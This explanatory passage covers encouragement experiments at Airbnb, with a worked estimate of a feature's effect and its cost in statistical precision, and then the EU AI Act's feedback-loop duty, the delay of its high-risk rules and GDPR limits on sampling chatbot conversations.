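Airbnb lets people in the control group opt in to new features where feasible. Kala and Wong, in *Experimental Design for Product Launches with Collaborative User Networks*, describe launches in which the company randomly assigns whole teams of hosts either to receive prompts to try a feature or to receive none. Hosts without prompts can still switch it on. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading because hosts choose for themselves, so the analysts start from the random assignment:

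effect of using the feature = difference in results between the groups / difference in uptake

Suppose 60% of hosts with prompts use the feature and 20% of the others do. If the group with prompts averages 0.2 more bookings per host, the feature adds an average of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 bookings for the hosts who use it only because of the prompt. This estimate doesn't apply to hosts who would have opted in anyway or who never use the feature. It also assumes that the prompt affects bookings only by getting hosts to use the feature, and that it doesn't discourage any host from using it.

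Dividing by 0.4 makes the standard error 2.5 times as large as it would be if everyone followed their assignment, so Airbnb would need about six times as many hosts for the same precision. If uptake without prompts later rose to 50%, that multiple would rise to 100. Opting in therefore suits a short launch better than a long holdback. It also does little to protect vulnerable users, who may not know that the feature exists or that they need it.

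### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to control feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but this doesn't oblige them to keep a random stream. A lender might comply by training for the worst case among rejected applicants, or avoid this duty by using a model that doesn't learn after release. Most film recommenders are not high-risk systems, so the duty wouldn't apply to them.

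The duty doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because technical standards were lacking. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so developers had little official guidance on which measures would be appropriate.

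The Act doesn't give companies general permission to read users' conversations either. Its Article 2, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, leaves EU law on data protection and confidential communications in force, apart from specific provisions elsewhere in the Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that samples conversations containing personal data needs a legal basis and may use only the data necessary for its purpose. Taking small samples, storing them briefly and removing names make these requirements easier to meet. But if the company also removes a patient's age and medicines, graders may no longer be able to tell that the chatbot's advice was dangerous.
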